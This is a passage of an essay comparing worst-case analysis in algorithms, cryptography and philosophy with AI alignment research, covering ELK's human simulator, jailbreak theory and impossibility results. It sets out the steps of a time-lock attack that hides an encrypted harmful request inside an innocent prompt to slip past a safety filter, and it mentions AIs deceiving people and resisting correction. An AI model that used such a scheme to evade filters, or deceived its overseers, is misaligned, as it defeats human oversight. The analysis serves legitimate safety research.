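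A flaw with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 shows how much the difference matters. If a flaw has frequency *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent tries hits it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for the 1-in-1,000 flaw before and after a partial solution makes it ten times rarer.

| Independent tries | Flaw in 1 of 1,000 | Flaw in 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
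| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 50,000 | Almost 100% | 99.3% |

Developers who train one model face the risk of failure only once, so for them the method that works 99.9% of the time is very different from the one that never works. But an attacker with 5,000 tries will almost certainly defeat the 99.9% method. That method helps a great deal against someone who gets 1,000 tries and hardly at all against someone who gets 50,000. These figures assume the attacker guesses blindly, and one who learns from failed attempts will need fewer tries, unless each failure risks alerting the defenders.

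Repeated use can produce a failure even without an attacker. A system that fails at random on one use in 1,000 will fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. The failure rate is still the right measure if each failure is a wrong answer that somebody can correct, but if a single failure would be irreversible, the number of uses matters as much as it does with an attacker.

Optimization that isn't hostile falls between the adversary and the random draw. Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, argued that any optimization, hostile or not, can turn small probabilities into large ones. A random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is almost never above 4, but the largest number in a big enough sample almost always is. In another of his examples, a search samples numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499. In a sample of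 ten, the winner may be near either end. In an enormous sample, it is almost certainly close to 1, because 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. If the reference point is 0.501 instead, the winner is almost certainly close to 0. A small error in the reference point therefore has little effect on a weak search but can reverse the result of a strong one.

Garrabrant's argument qualifies the claim that only the frequency of bad models matters in training. Gradient descent selects for high scores rather than for harm. Suppose one in 1,000 candidate models is dangerous. If it scores the same as the others and training is equally likely to pick any of them, the chance of getting it is 0.1%. If it scores slightly better and the search is thorough, the chance approaches 100%. In the SmartVault, labeling errors give the human simulator this kind of advantage. Developers need to know both how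 common the bad models are and whether training rewards whatever makes them bad.

The SmartVault example involves both kinds of selection. Action sequences that tamper with the camera may be a tiny fraction of those open to the vault's AI, but a strong search for good-looking footage will tend to find one, so the breaker is right to ask only whether such a sequence exists. But whether training produces a human simulator depends on what gradient descent tends to find, and a strategy that made the simulator unlikely would be worth having.

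ARC applies the worst-case criterion to both questions. For the second, it reasons as cryptographers do that a solution for the worst case would also work in milder ones. That can justify using the criterion to choose research problems, but it doesn't show that a scheme that fails the test is useless. Shlegeris thought people should respond differently in each case to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. Someone who expects an adversary can agree that the bad action is strange and point out that the adversary is looking for strange actions, but if the worry is about what training happens to produce, they have to argue about how common the bad models are.

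A training method that cut the chance of a misaligned model from 10% to 1% would remove nine-tenths of that risk, even though a reviewer could still describe a case where it fails. A filter that blocks nine-tenths of the harmful plans open to an already misaligned model offers less protection, because a model that can search its options freely may only need to search ten times longer to find one that the filter misses.

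## How well worst-case hardness predicts practice in algorithms and machine learning

Computer scientists have used worst-case analysis for more than half a century, and they also know how well many of these algorithms work in practice. The analysis judges an algorithm by the input of a given size that it handles worst. That input corresponds to the breaker's test case, although a failure here usually means a slow run rather than an unsafe system. If an algorithm with a terrible worst case nearly always runs fast, the counterexample is valid but a poor guide to whether people should use the algorithm.

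### The simplex method

Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, says that perhaps the most famous failure of worst-case analysis concerns linear programming, which means maximizing a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025) gives the example of a company that makes *a* armoires, *b* beds and *c* chairs a month for a profit proportional to 3*a* + 2*b* + *c*. It can make at most 50 items, including at most 20 armoires, and has wood for fewer than 24 chairs. Its best plan is to make 20 armoires and 30 beds.

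The plans that satisfy every constraint form a solid with flat faces, and if there is a best plan, at least one is at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in the 1940s, starts at one corner and moves along edges to better corners until no neighboring corner is better. The rule for choosing which edge to take is called a pivot rule.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published linear programs on which a standard pivot rule goes through every corner. University of Victoria's *How fast is the Simplex method?* gives a version that, with three variables, asks for the maximum of 100*x*₁ + 10*x*₂ + *x*₃ subject to these constraints, with no variable below zero:

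- *x*₁ ≤ 1
- 20*x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 100
- 200*x*₁ + 20*x*₂ + *x*₃ ≤ 10,000

The rule always makes the change with the largest gain per unit. Working through it by hand gives this path:

| Step | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 80 | 0 | 900 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 80 | 8,200 | 9,100 |
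| 6 | 1 | 0 | 9,800 | 9,900 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Raising *x*₃ first would have reached the best corner in one step. The rule starts with *x*₁ because each unit of it is worth the most, even though the constraints allow only one unit. With *n* variables the path takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps. At *n* = 50 that is about 10¹⁵ steps, which would take about 36 years at a million steps a second.

The simplex method usually takes far fewer steps on practical problems than in the worst case. Dantzig reported that on problems with *m* constraints, for *m* below 50, it usually takes fewer than 3*m*/2 steps and only rarely 3*m*. On much larger problems, the number of steps still grows roughly in proportion to the problem's dimensions, according to *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025).

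Worst-case analysis also ranked the alternatives badly. The ellipsoid method was the first linear programming algorithm with a proven polynomial worst case (the running time grows at most as a fixed power of the input size). Anyone choosing by that criterion would have picked it over simplex, but it cannot compete with simplex in practice. Roughgarden adds that interior-point methods, which came five years later, have a polynomial worst case and do compete with simplex, so the search for a good worst case eventually produced a workable method.

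### Worst input, then a little noise

Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed a measure between the worst case and the average. For the simplex method it works as follows:

1. An adversary picks any linear program, scaled so that its numbers are not too large.
2. Chance adds a small random amount to every number in the constraints, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
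3. The analyst averages the running time over the noise, then takes the highest average the adversary could have forced.

If *T*(*x*) is the running time on input *x* and *g* is random noise, the three measures are:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Worst case | max over *x* of *T*(*x*) |
| Average case | expected *T*(*x*) for a random *x* |
| Smoothed | max over *x* of the expected *T*(*x* + σ*g*) |

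The smoothed measure approaches the worst case as σ shrinks to zero, and the average case as the noise becomes much larger than the adversary's numbers. If the measure is low for small σ, slow inputs are isolated, so slightly changing the numbers in a slow input usually produces a fast one.

Spielman and Teng proved that the simplex method has polynomial smoothed running time. Their first bound was about σ⁻³⁰*d*⁵⁵*n*⁸⁶ steps for *d* variables, *n* constraints and noise of size σ, which is far too large to predict anything. Later researchers lowered it, and Bach and Huiberts reached σ^(−1/2)*d*^(11/4)(log *n*)^(7/4), up to a constant. When the noise gets 100 times smaller, the original bound grows by a factor of 10⁶⁰ and the new one by a factor of 10.

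Earlier proofs had relied on the noise in the data to keep the algorithm off bad paths. Bach and Huiberts let the algorithm pick a random objective, start from the corner that is best for that objective, and shift gradually toward the real one. They also built smoothed programs in which the corners are so far apart that no simplex method could depend less on σ, except by logarithmic factors. Heiko Röglin, a computer scientist at the University of Bonn, told Quanta Magazine that this was "the first really convincing explanation for the method's practical efficiency". Huiberts said explaining the roughly linear growth would need a completely new strategy.

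She and Bach also doubted how much smoothed analysis explains. Their paper with two other researchers, *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025), points out that fewer than 0.1% of the entries in most real linear programs are non-zero, while the noise makes every entry non-zero. If the noise changes only the non-zero entries, a version of Klee and Minty's example still takes exponentially many steps under Bland's rule, another standard pivot rule. The noise also can't always represent measurement error. In one real problem, changing a constraint's untidy-looking coefficients independently by 0.1% made the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average.

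Bach and colleagues therefore studied the software, reading the source code of two solvers and the manuals of two others, and talking to their developers. Solvers accept solutions that break a constraint by around one part in a million, and they are designed to perturb the problem by similar amounts before starting. The team built these features into a mathematical model and proved a polynomial bound without adding noise to the constraint coefficients. The model makes simplifying assumptions, including exact arithmetic and a pivot rule chosen because it is easier to analyze. But it suggests that implementation tricks theorists had treated as incidental partly explain why the solvers are fast in practice. Klee and Minty's counterexample was correct for the textbook algorithm, but the solvers people used ran a slightly different one.

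### Satisfiability and neural networks

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer is easy to check, and that an algorithm that is fast on every formula would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose answers are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. Yet Roughgarden reports that solvers frequently handle formulas with millions of variables in a reasonable time.

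A modern SAT solver guesses the value of a variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it records which guesses caused it and never tries that combination again. Researchers have looked for features that make a formula easy to solve, such as the pattern of which variables appear together or the length of the shortest proof that it has no solution. In 2020 Roughgarden still described the solvers' performance as a mystery, so it is less fully explained than that of simplex.

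However, not all the hard cases are contrived. A formula can state that *n* + 1 pigeons fit into *n* holes with one pigeon per hole. This is obviously false, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the type of reasoning these solvers use needs exponentially many steps to refute it. An engineer with a new kind of formula has to run the solver to find out whether it can solve the formula.

In the late 1980s Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved a similar hardness result for a neural network with three nodes, two of which feed the third. Each node outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. It is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make this network label every example in a given set correctly. Such hardness with only three nodes might make training a large network look hopeless.

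The proof shows that no fast method works for every set of examples, unless SAT can also be solved quickly. It doesn't show that typical examples are hard, or that training stays hard when the developer can add nodes. Roughgarden says that people once dismissed this kind of training problem as intractable, but that variants of gradient descent often find a good solution quickly, and sometimes the best one. Theorists have since proved that these methods succeed on some restricted classes of problem, but those classes don't cover everything developers train.

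In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a random one, so that an image of a frog might have the label "truck". With the training settings unchanged, the networks still learned to fit the training set perfectly, and they did so quickly once the fitting had started. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels. So the ease of training can't depend on the examples making sense, and it probably has more to do with the size of the networks.

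Since the random labels had no connection with the images, the networks were wrong on 90% of new images, which is what guessing among ten classes gives. On real labels, the same kinds of network do well on new images. This is a problem for the standard worst-case bounds in learning theory, which have roughly this form:

test error ≤ training error + penalty

The penalty depends on the number of examples and on how varied a set of functions the network can represent. Both are the same for real and random labels, so the penalty is too. With random labels, the training error is 0% and the test error is 90%, so the penalty must be at least 90 percentage points. The bound therefore allows an error of 90% or more on the real labels, which is true but of no use to the developer.

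Rademacher complexity, a common way to set the penalty, measures how well a set of functions can match random labels on average, and it reaches its maximum when a network can match them perfectly. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) concludes that in most cases the measure is too weak to capture what deep networks do. Developers also use regularization, which discourages complicated solutions, but Zhang and colleagues found it neither necessary nor sufficient for good results on new data.

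Researchers have several partial explanations for why neural networks generalize well. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on random labels still learn properties of the images. This sometimes helped when the networks were then trained on fresh images, but it could also hurt, because the later layers had become too specialized. The leading explanations in Roughgarden include helpful structure in real data and gradient descent's tendency to find solutions that generalize. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the question as a puzzle, because the learning algorithm generalizes well without having a simple set of models to choose from.

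A breaker could object to training any large image classifier because it might memorize its training images and label new ones at random. Such a network would score perfectly in training, and Zhang and colleagues' random-label result showed that real networks have the capacity to memorize this much. The human simulator counterexample in the ELK report has the same form, since the simulator also fits the training data and goes wrong later. Under ARC's rules, the breaker would have a strong case against the classifier, but in practice gradient descent usually finds a network that generalizes.

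The example shows that when the training data doesn't rule out a model, that is only weak evidence that training will produce it. It does not show that gradient descent would find the direct translator. An image classifier is tested on new images similar to the old ones, and people can check its answers. The human simulator gives wrong answers in situations unlike any in training, and it uses a simple strategy that could also generalize well.

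### When someone picks the input to cause trouble

Hash tables have the opposite history, since their good average performance gave false reassurance. A hash table stores items in numbered buckets, and a hash function computes each item's bucket number from its key, such as a name or web address. The program can then go straight to the right bucket. If several keys share a bucket, the program keeps them in a list and searches it item by item.

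With *b* buckets and *n* random keys, the chance that they all land in the same bucket is (1/*b*)ⁿ⁻¹. For 1,000 buckets and only ten keys, that is 1 in 10²⁷. A programmer who thinks about typical inputs can ignore it. But if someone arranges for 90,000 keys to collide, inserting them takes about 4 billion comparisons, because the program checks each new key against all the earlier ones.

Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed how little computation an attacker needs to do this. The hash function in the programming language Perl starts with a value of zero and updates it as it reads each character of a key. Crosby and Wallach searched for eight-letter strings that bring this value back to zero. Joining any of these strings together also gives zero. In 30 minutes on an ordinary computer they found 46, and joining them in threes gave 46³,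 or about 97,000, keys with the same hash value.

They did the same for a second version of Perl with a different hash function, and also attacked Squid, which stores copies of web pages, and Bro, which monitors networks for intruders:

| Program and task | Other input | Colliding input |
|---|---|---|
| Perl 5.6.1, 90,000 strings | Under 2 seconds | 6,506 seconds |
| Perl 5.8.0, 90,000 strings | Under 2 seconds | 6,838 seconds |
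| Bro, 64,000 packets | 0.86 minutes | 44.5 minutes |
| Squid, 143,000 web addresses | 10.55 minutes | 14.57 minutes |

The Perl test used two sets of strings, each built to attack a different version of Perl. The strings that tied up one version for almost two hours were harmless to the other, so an attacker needs to know which algorithm the victim is running. The effect on Squid was modest. The effect on Bro was larger. An attacker sending data more slowly than a dial-up modem could make Bro drop 71% of its traffic, which would be a good way to hide a second attack.

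A remedy, universal hashing, had been known for more than twenty years, since 1979. The program picks its hash function at random from a large family and keeps the choice secret, so any two keys have only a small chance of colliding, no matter who chose them. Textbooks recommended it for adversarial settings, but Crosby and Wallach said that programmers did not usually follow this advice. Some feared it would be slow. In a test with data too large for the processor's fast memory, Crosby and Wallach's version handled 33 megabytes a second, against 50 for a very simple unprotected function. Here the analyzable scheme was also workable, and programmers who relied on typical performance had passed over it.

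Some defenses were cruder. The Apache web server accepted at most 100 header fields in a request by default, which kept the lists too short to cause serious delays. One program for looking up internet addresses stopped searching a list after 100 entries. Both measures leave the bad case in place but limit the damage, which can be enough when the damage is lost time.

Cryptography needs another standard, because its designers want the attacker's problem to be hard. A program usually generates a user's key at random, so a problem that is hard only on rare inputs would leave almost every key weak, and NP-completeness is not enough to rule this out. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based an encryption scheme on the problem of choosing numbers from a list to reach a given total, which is NP-complete in general. Their keys used a special kind of list in disguise. Adi Shamir broke the basic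 scheme a few years later without making the general problem any easier, because the lists in the keys were not hard cases of it.

### Who or what chooses the input

Roughgarden compares the assumption behind worst-case analysis to Murphy's Law, since it supposes that someone chose the input to make this particular algorithm fail. Outside security, he calls it "a rather paranoid and incoherent way" to think about a problem. The cases above mostly bear him out:

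| Case | Who or what chooses the input | What predicts performance |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | People planning production or transport | Speed on practical problems |
| SAT solvers | Engineers with a problem to solve | Tests on similar formulas |
| Image classifiers | Ordinary collections of images | Error on new images of the same kind |
| Hash tables on a network | Possibly an attacker who knows the hash function | The worst case |
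| Encryption keys | A random process set up by the designer | Hardness of typical keys |

A worst-case guarantee of good performance holds in every setting, provided the analyst has modeled the algorithm correctly. A bad worst-case result predicts poor performance in practice when whoever chooses the inputs knows the algorithm and wants it to fail. Otherwise, its relevance depends on how common the bad inputs are. Average-case results can also mislead. Roughgarden (2020) notes in *Distributional Analysis* that the only input distributions simple enough to analyze may be unrealistic.

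Worst-case analysis can also fail to separate good methods from bad ones. Computers keep recently used blocks of data, called pages, in a small fast memory, and when it is full they must choose a page to remove. For any fixed rule, an adversary can always request a page that is missing, so every rule has a worst-case failure rate of 100%. In practice, removing the page that has gone unused the longest usually works better than removing the one that arrived first. Roughgarden shows that worst-case analysis can distinguish these two rules if it limits how many distinct pages a program can request in a given stretch. If *n* requests in a row never involve more than about √*n* distinct pages, the better rule fails on at most 1% of requests in the long run when the fast memory holds 10,000 pages. This guarantee covers the worst case only among inputs that meet the limit, as those from real programs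 tend to do.

Roughgarden rates worst-case analysis differently for three uses. It predicts performance well only for algorithms whose speed varies little between inputs of the same size, and it is middling at ranking algorithms. But it has been "tremendously useful" for organizing the search for new ones, with thousands of results, many of them practical. Christiano's defense of working on the worst case depends mainly on this last use. The record supports him on that use, but it gives much less support for treating a scheme's failure in review as a prediction that it will fail in practice.

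Roughgarden chose his examples because worst-case analysis had failed on them, so we can't use them to estimate how often it fails. He says it works well for most of the algorithms in an undergraduate course. The person choosing the inputs can also change after the algorithm is in use. Crosby and Wallach warned that some programs were safe only because network addresses were too short to give an attacker many colliding keys, and that longer addresses would remove this protection. For an AI system, the equivalent change would be from a model that meets odd situations by chance to one that searches for gaps in its safeguards.

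Alignment researchers also lack the kind of track record that justified relying on simplex. Simplex users could see how long each run took, and decades of fast runs gave them good reason to ignore Klee and Minty's example. In ELK, humans cannot check the answers, so a long series of apparently correct ones would not show whether researchers had a direct translator or a human simulator.

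## How repeated counterexamples turn into impossibility results

After enough failures, a builder may start to suspect that every scheme will fail for the same reason. *My research methodology* describes what Christiano does at that stage. He rechecks whether any of the failure stories contradict what he knows, and sometimes he adds an assumption about the world and throws out the stories that violate it. He moves on to explaining why alignment might be impossible, his second "victory condition", only if the stories hold up.

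In 2021 he estimated a 25–50% chance of success, so he had good reason to want even a failure to be useful. He was willing to gamble partly because failure would probably still reveal some "hard cases", simple situations in which it seems inevitable that an AI will deceive people and resist correction.

Christiano hoped for this outcome because he thought researchers in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or get a clear picture of why they can't. But he also called the statement of the alignment problem "incredibly imprecise", because nobody has defined what counts as a plausible story or listed the facts about the world that a scheme may rely on. A proof that no scheme works would need both, although a breaker can find counterexamples without them.

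Researchers may also run out of schemes without learning why they all failed. Work on ELK has so far come closer to this than to an impossibility result. ARC found counterexamples that defeat whole families of contest entries, but its contest reports contain no proof that every strategy must fail.

### Schemes, situations and requirements

Suppose *C* is a class of schemes, *W* is a set of situations and *R* is a requirement. A solution and an impossibility result then make opposite claims:

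- **Solution:** some scheme in *C* meets *R* in every situation in *W*.
- **Impossibility:** for every scheme in *C*, there is a situation in *W* where it fails *R*.

A hundred counterexamples prove the second claim for only a hundred schemes. Proving it for the whole class requires a method for constructing, for any scheme in the class, a situation where that scheme fails. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski found such a method for a class of definitions of knowledge.

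A standard impossibility result concerns a checker that decides whether any given program will ever do something harmful. A programmer can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does harm if and only if the checker labels it safe. The checker must then either give the wrong answer or never answer. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses related results to argue that no universal procedure can certify highly capable AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably. "Completely" means that the procedure approves every safe system, and engineers often work without this guarantee. For example, many compilers reject some programs that would have run correctly, and programmers rewrite those programs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under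 restricted conditions.

A theorist can make impossibility easier to prove by narrowing *C*, widening *W* or making *R* stricter. An alarming theorem may therefore apply only to a few schemes, or depend on a very strange situation or a requirement nobody needs to meet in full. Failures are also less serious if each scheme fails in a different situation. The program that defeats one checker might not defeat another, so a developer could use both. One of Christiano's hard cases would be worse, because all the schemes would fail in it and switching between them would not help.

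### Preferences and behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do. Researchers usually assume that the person acts optimally apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could infer without assuming anything about how rational the person is.

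"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models a person as two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* scores each action in each situation. The planner *p* contains all the person's skills and biases, and it turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in each situation. The observer already knows π perfectly, so watching for longer would not help. The observer has to find a planner and a reward function for which *p*(*R*) = π.

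Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. At least three pairs explain this, and a helper who wanted to maximize the person's reward would do something different in each case:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Person chooses | Helper brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea | Coffee |
| Takes tea regardless of reward | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

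The top row describes a perfect maximizer of *R* and the middle row a perfect minimizer of −*R*. Reversing both the sign of every reward and the planner's aim leaves every choice unchanged, so the two act identically however many situations the observer sees. Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because the planner might ignore the reward, as in the bottom row.

When several explanations fit the data equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. A program that describes the true pair needs only a little more code to compute the policy and build one of the pairs in the table from that policy, so those pairs can't be much more complex than the true one. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish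 what a person wants from its exact opposite.

This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, but did not prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the ones in the table, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision.

ELK has a similar difficulty, since a direct translator and a human simulator can both fit the training data, and the simulator may be simpler. But people guess each other's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. Someone who assumes that people rarely try to get the worst possible result can rule out the minimizer. Armstrong and Mindermann saw "no reason for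 despair" in their theorem and proposed looking for the smallest sufficient set of such assumptions. But the observer can't confirm these assumptions from behavior alone, so a mistaken one could go unnoticed.

### Attackers and filters

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf and colleagues (2023) gave a theoretical argument that making an unwanted behavior rarer without removing it does not make a model safe from users who write prompts designed to bring the behavior out. They cited jailbreaks, in which users trick a chatbot into dropping its restrictions, as evidence that such prompts work in practice, and called for more reliable safety mechanisms. The result depends on an attacker choosing the prompts. When users aren't trying to cause the behavior, making it rarer still reduces harm.

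Developers can also put a filter in front of a model to block harmful requests. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, showed that there could be models that no fast filter can protect. Their attack works like this:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request. The key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, which takes a long calculation to solve.
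2. The encrypted request looks like a string of random digits. The attacker feeds it to a program that writes innocent prompts, in place of the random numbers the program normally uses to choose its words.
3. The filter sees an ordinary prompt and doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it lets the prompt through.
4. The model works out which digits produced the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

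The puzzle has to be quick to make but slow to solve. In the version Ball and colleagues use, the solver starts with a number and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*, the product of two secret primes. If *n* is 77 and the starting number is 2, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can get there faster. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and billions of squarings, the attacker can still find the answer quickly because they know the primes, but the filter can't.

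The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the filter can't inspect the model's internals when in use. It also needs a model that decodes hidden requests, and Ball and colleagues admitted that the one they constructed may be contrived. They saw the result as a warning against overconfidence in filters. They pointed out that a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network had once looked like a theoretical edge case, but attackers used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. The theft is a good reason to take strange flaws seriously when attackers can search for them, but it isn't evidence of how many real models can decode hidden requests.

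Ball and colleagues also proved a result about filters that check the model's answers, and this one holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Their proof constructs both the model and a definition of harm, under which an answer is harmful if it hides a puzzle with a harmful solution. The definition represents real consequences that nobody can work out in advance. They agreed that such filters are trivial to build if people can easily tell which answers are harmful.

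They concluded that safety can't come only from filters outside the model. Their theorems don't cover a safeguard that reads the model's internals, but its designers would need a way to extract the knowledge encoded in those internals, which is the problem ELK tries to solve.

### The cost of agreement

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) treats alignment as a conversation in which *N* agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about *M* objectives, such as honesty or privacy. The conversation ends when, for each objective, any two agents' estimates of how well things are going are very likely to be within a small amount ε of each other. The agents may start with different beliefs, but they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

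Nayebi proved that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every way of conducting the conversation requires a number of bits at least proportional to

*M N*² log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this amount, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Nayebi called this a best-case model, since real agents are less rational and have limited computing power. The agents are ideal, but the objectives and starting beliefs are the hardest Nayebi could construct. Real objectives and beliefs may be much easier, just as most production plans are much easier for the simplex method than its worst case.

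The formula also gives manageable numbers when the inputs are small. With 1,000 objectives, ten agents and an ε of 0.01, it gives about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes, ignoring the unknown constant factor. The number of bits becomes impractically large if every possible state of the world needs its own objective, because 50 yes-or-no facts can combine in about 10¹⁵ ways. Nayebi proved a higher bound for conversations in which the agents first settle on shared starting beliefs and no single bit has much effect. This bound grows with the number of possible states, so even a few objectives can require many bits.

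Nayebi also gave a procedure by which the agents always reach agreement eventually, so the barrier is the resources this takes. He concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and recommends seeking consensus on a small set of them. He also recommends concentrating human oversight on the situations that matter most for safety, because a limited sample will miss many of the rare states where mistakes are harmful.

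### Two proofs that redirected their fields

In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson published an impossibility proof about consensus, the problem of getting several computers to agree on one value, such as whether to complete a bank transfer. They assumed that every message arrives eventually but may take any length of time, and that one computer may crash. They proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the computers will reach a decision under these conditions.

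A computer can't tell whether another has crashed or is only slow. If it waits, it may wait forever, and if it goes ahead, the other computer may have decided differently. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that any protocol has a starting state from which either decision is still possible. They then showed that someone who controls when messages arrive can always steer the computers from one undecided state to another, so that they never reach a decision.

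The three did not think they had shown that consensus was unsolvable in practice. They called for more realistic models of timing and less strict requirements, and researchers provided both. In 1983, after an early version of the proof had appeared, Michael Ben-Or published a protocol in which the computers flip coins and finish with probability 1. In 1988, Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer published work on partial synchrony, in which message delays stay below a limit after some unknown moment. Their protocols never let two computers decide differently, even when messages are late, and reach a decision once the delays stay within the limit. For example, if a group of five computers requires three to support any decision, it can survive two crashes, and any two groups of three share a member that can prevent conflicting decisions. Later protocols such as Paxos, which many databases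 use in some form, make the same compromise.

Boaz Barak and six colleagues did something similar for program obfuscation in 2001. An obfuscator scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. Under the definition they examined, someone who has the scrambled code must learn nothing more than they could by running the program on inputs of their choice. Barak and his colleagues constructed a program with two parts that no obfuscator can protect:

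- One part returns a secret number when given a secret password, and zero otherwise.
- The other part takes a piece of code as its input and answers "yes" if that code turns the password into the secret number.

Someone who can only run the program will almost never see a "yes", because they would have to guess the secrets. But anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can give the first part to the second as input and get a "yes" immediately.

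The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Sanjam Garg and five colleagues published the first candidate construction only in 2013. It wasn't obvious that the weaker definition would be useful, but cryptographers soon used it to build many other tools. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai based a construction on well-studied assumptions. Such constructions have been far too slow for everyday software. Ball and colleagues mention that indistinguishability obfuscation can be used to make time-lock puzzles, so a goal proposed in response to one impossibility result can now help prove another.

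### What made those proofs productive

Both proofs ruled out a requirement that people could partly do without. A bank can tolerate a delayed transfer as long as its computers never record two different outcomes. Each proof also had precisely stated assumptions, so researchers could change one and see what became possible. Some of the people who wrote the proofs did this work themselves. Lynch helped write both consensus papers, and Barak's team proposed the weaker definition. But these are famous successes, so they don't show how often an impossibility proof leads to something useful.

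Among the alignment results, Armstrong and Mindermann's and Nayebi's come closest to this pattern, because they identify an assumption that researchers could change and suggest what to try instead. But developers can't always relax a safety requirement as easily as a bank can accept a delay. If one missed deception could be catastrophic, a filter that catches only most deceptions may not be good enough.

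A limit is also useful when it shows how much room for improvement remains. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the most reward a model can gain for a given amount of change from its original behavior. In tests on safety and summarization, best-of-N, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to this limit. Developers can therefore see that a better training method wouldn't gain much more on those measures. But the limit assumes an ideal source of scores, which people lack when they can't check the answers.

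Developers can also use impossibility results as excuses. *Position* (2025) argues that RLHF can't represent diverse values well, resist attacks and remain computationally tractable all at once. It also warns that developers might use this result to justify biased systems, and recommends making them disclose the trade-offs they chose. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls a different set of three goals a "trilemma", but it uses them only as an engineering checklist and does not claim that developers must always sacrifice one.

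Christiano's second victory condition gives researchers a reason to look for impossibility proofs, as critics suspect. But the results above are weak evidence that counterexample review produces such proofs, since Armstrong and Mindermann started from inverse reinforcement learning, Ball and colleagues from cryptography, and Nayebi from mathematical work on how people with different beliefs come to agree.

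A commenter on *My research methodology* suggested another use for a negative result. If researchers showed that some facts about how AI systems work made egregious misalignment certain or very hard to prevent, that would be a reason to push against building AI that way.

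## Sixty years of counterexamples to definitions of knowledge

Demski remarked that the builder-breaker game resembles the ordinary method of analytic philosophy. One philosopher proposes a definition, another describes a case that it gets wrong, and the first revises the definition. Perhaps the best-known example is the attempt to define knowledge of facts, such as knowing that a train leaves at noon, as opposed to knowing a person or knowing how to swim.

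Around 1960 several philosophers held something like the following view. A person *S* knows a proposition *p* if and only if:

1. *p* is true,
2. *S* believes *p*, and
3. *S* is justified in believing *p*.

This is the justified true belief (JTB) analysis. The third condition excludes lucky guesses. "If and only if" means that, in every possible case, anyone who knows *p* meets all three conditions and anyone who meets all three knows *p*. A single case can refute either claim.

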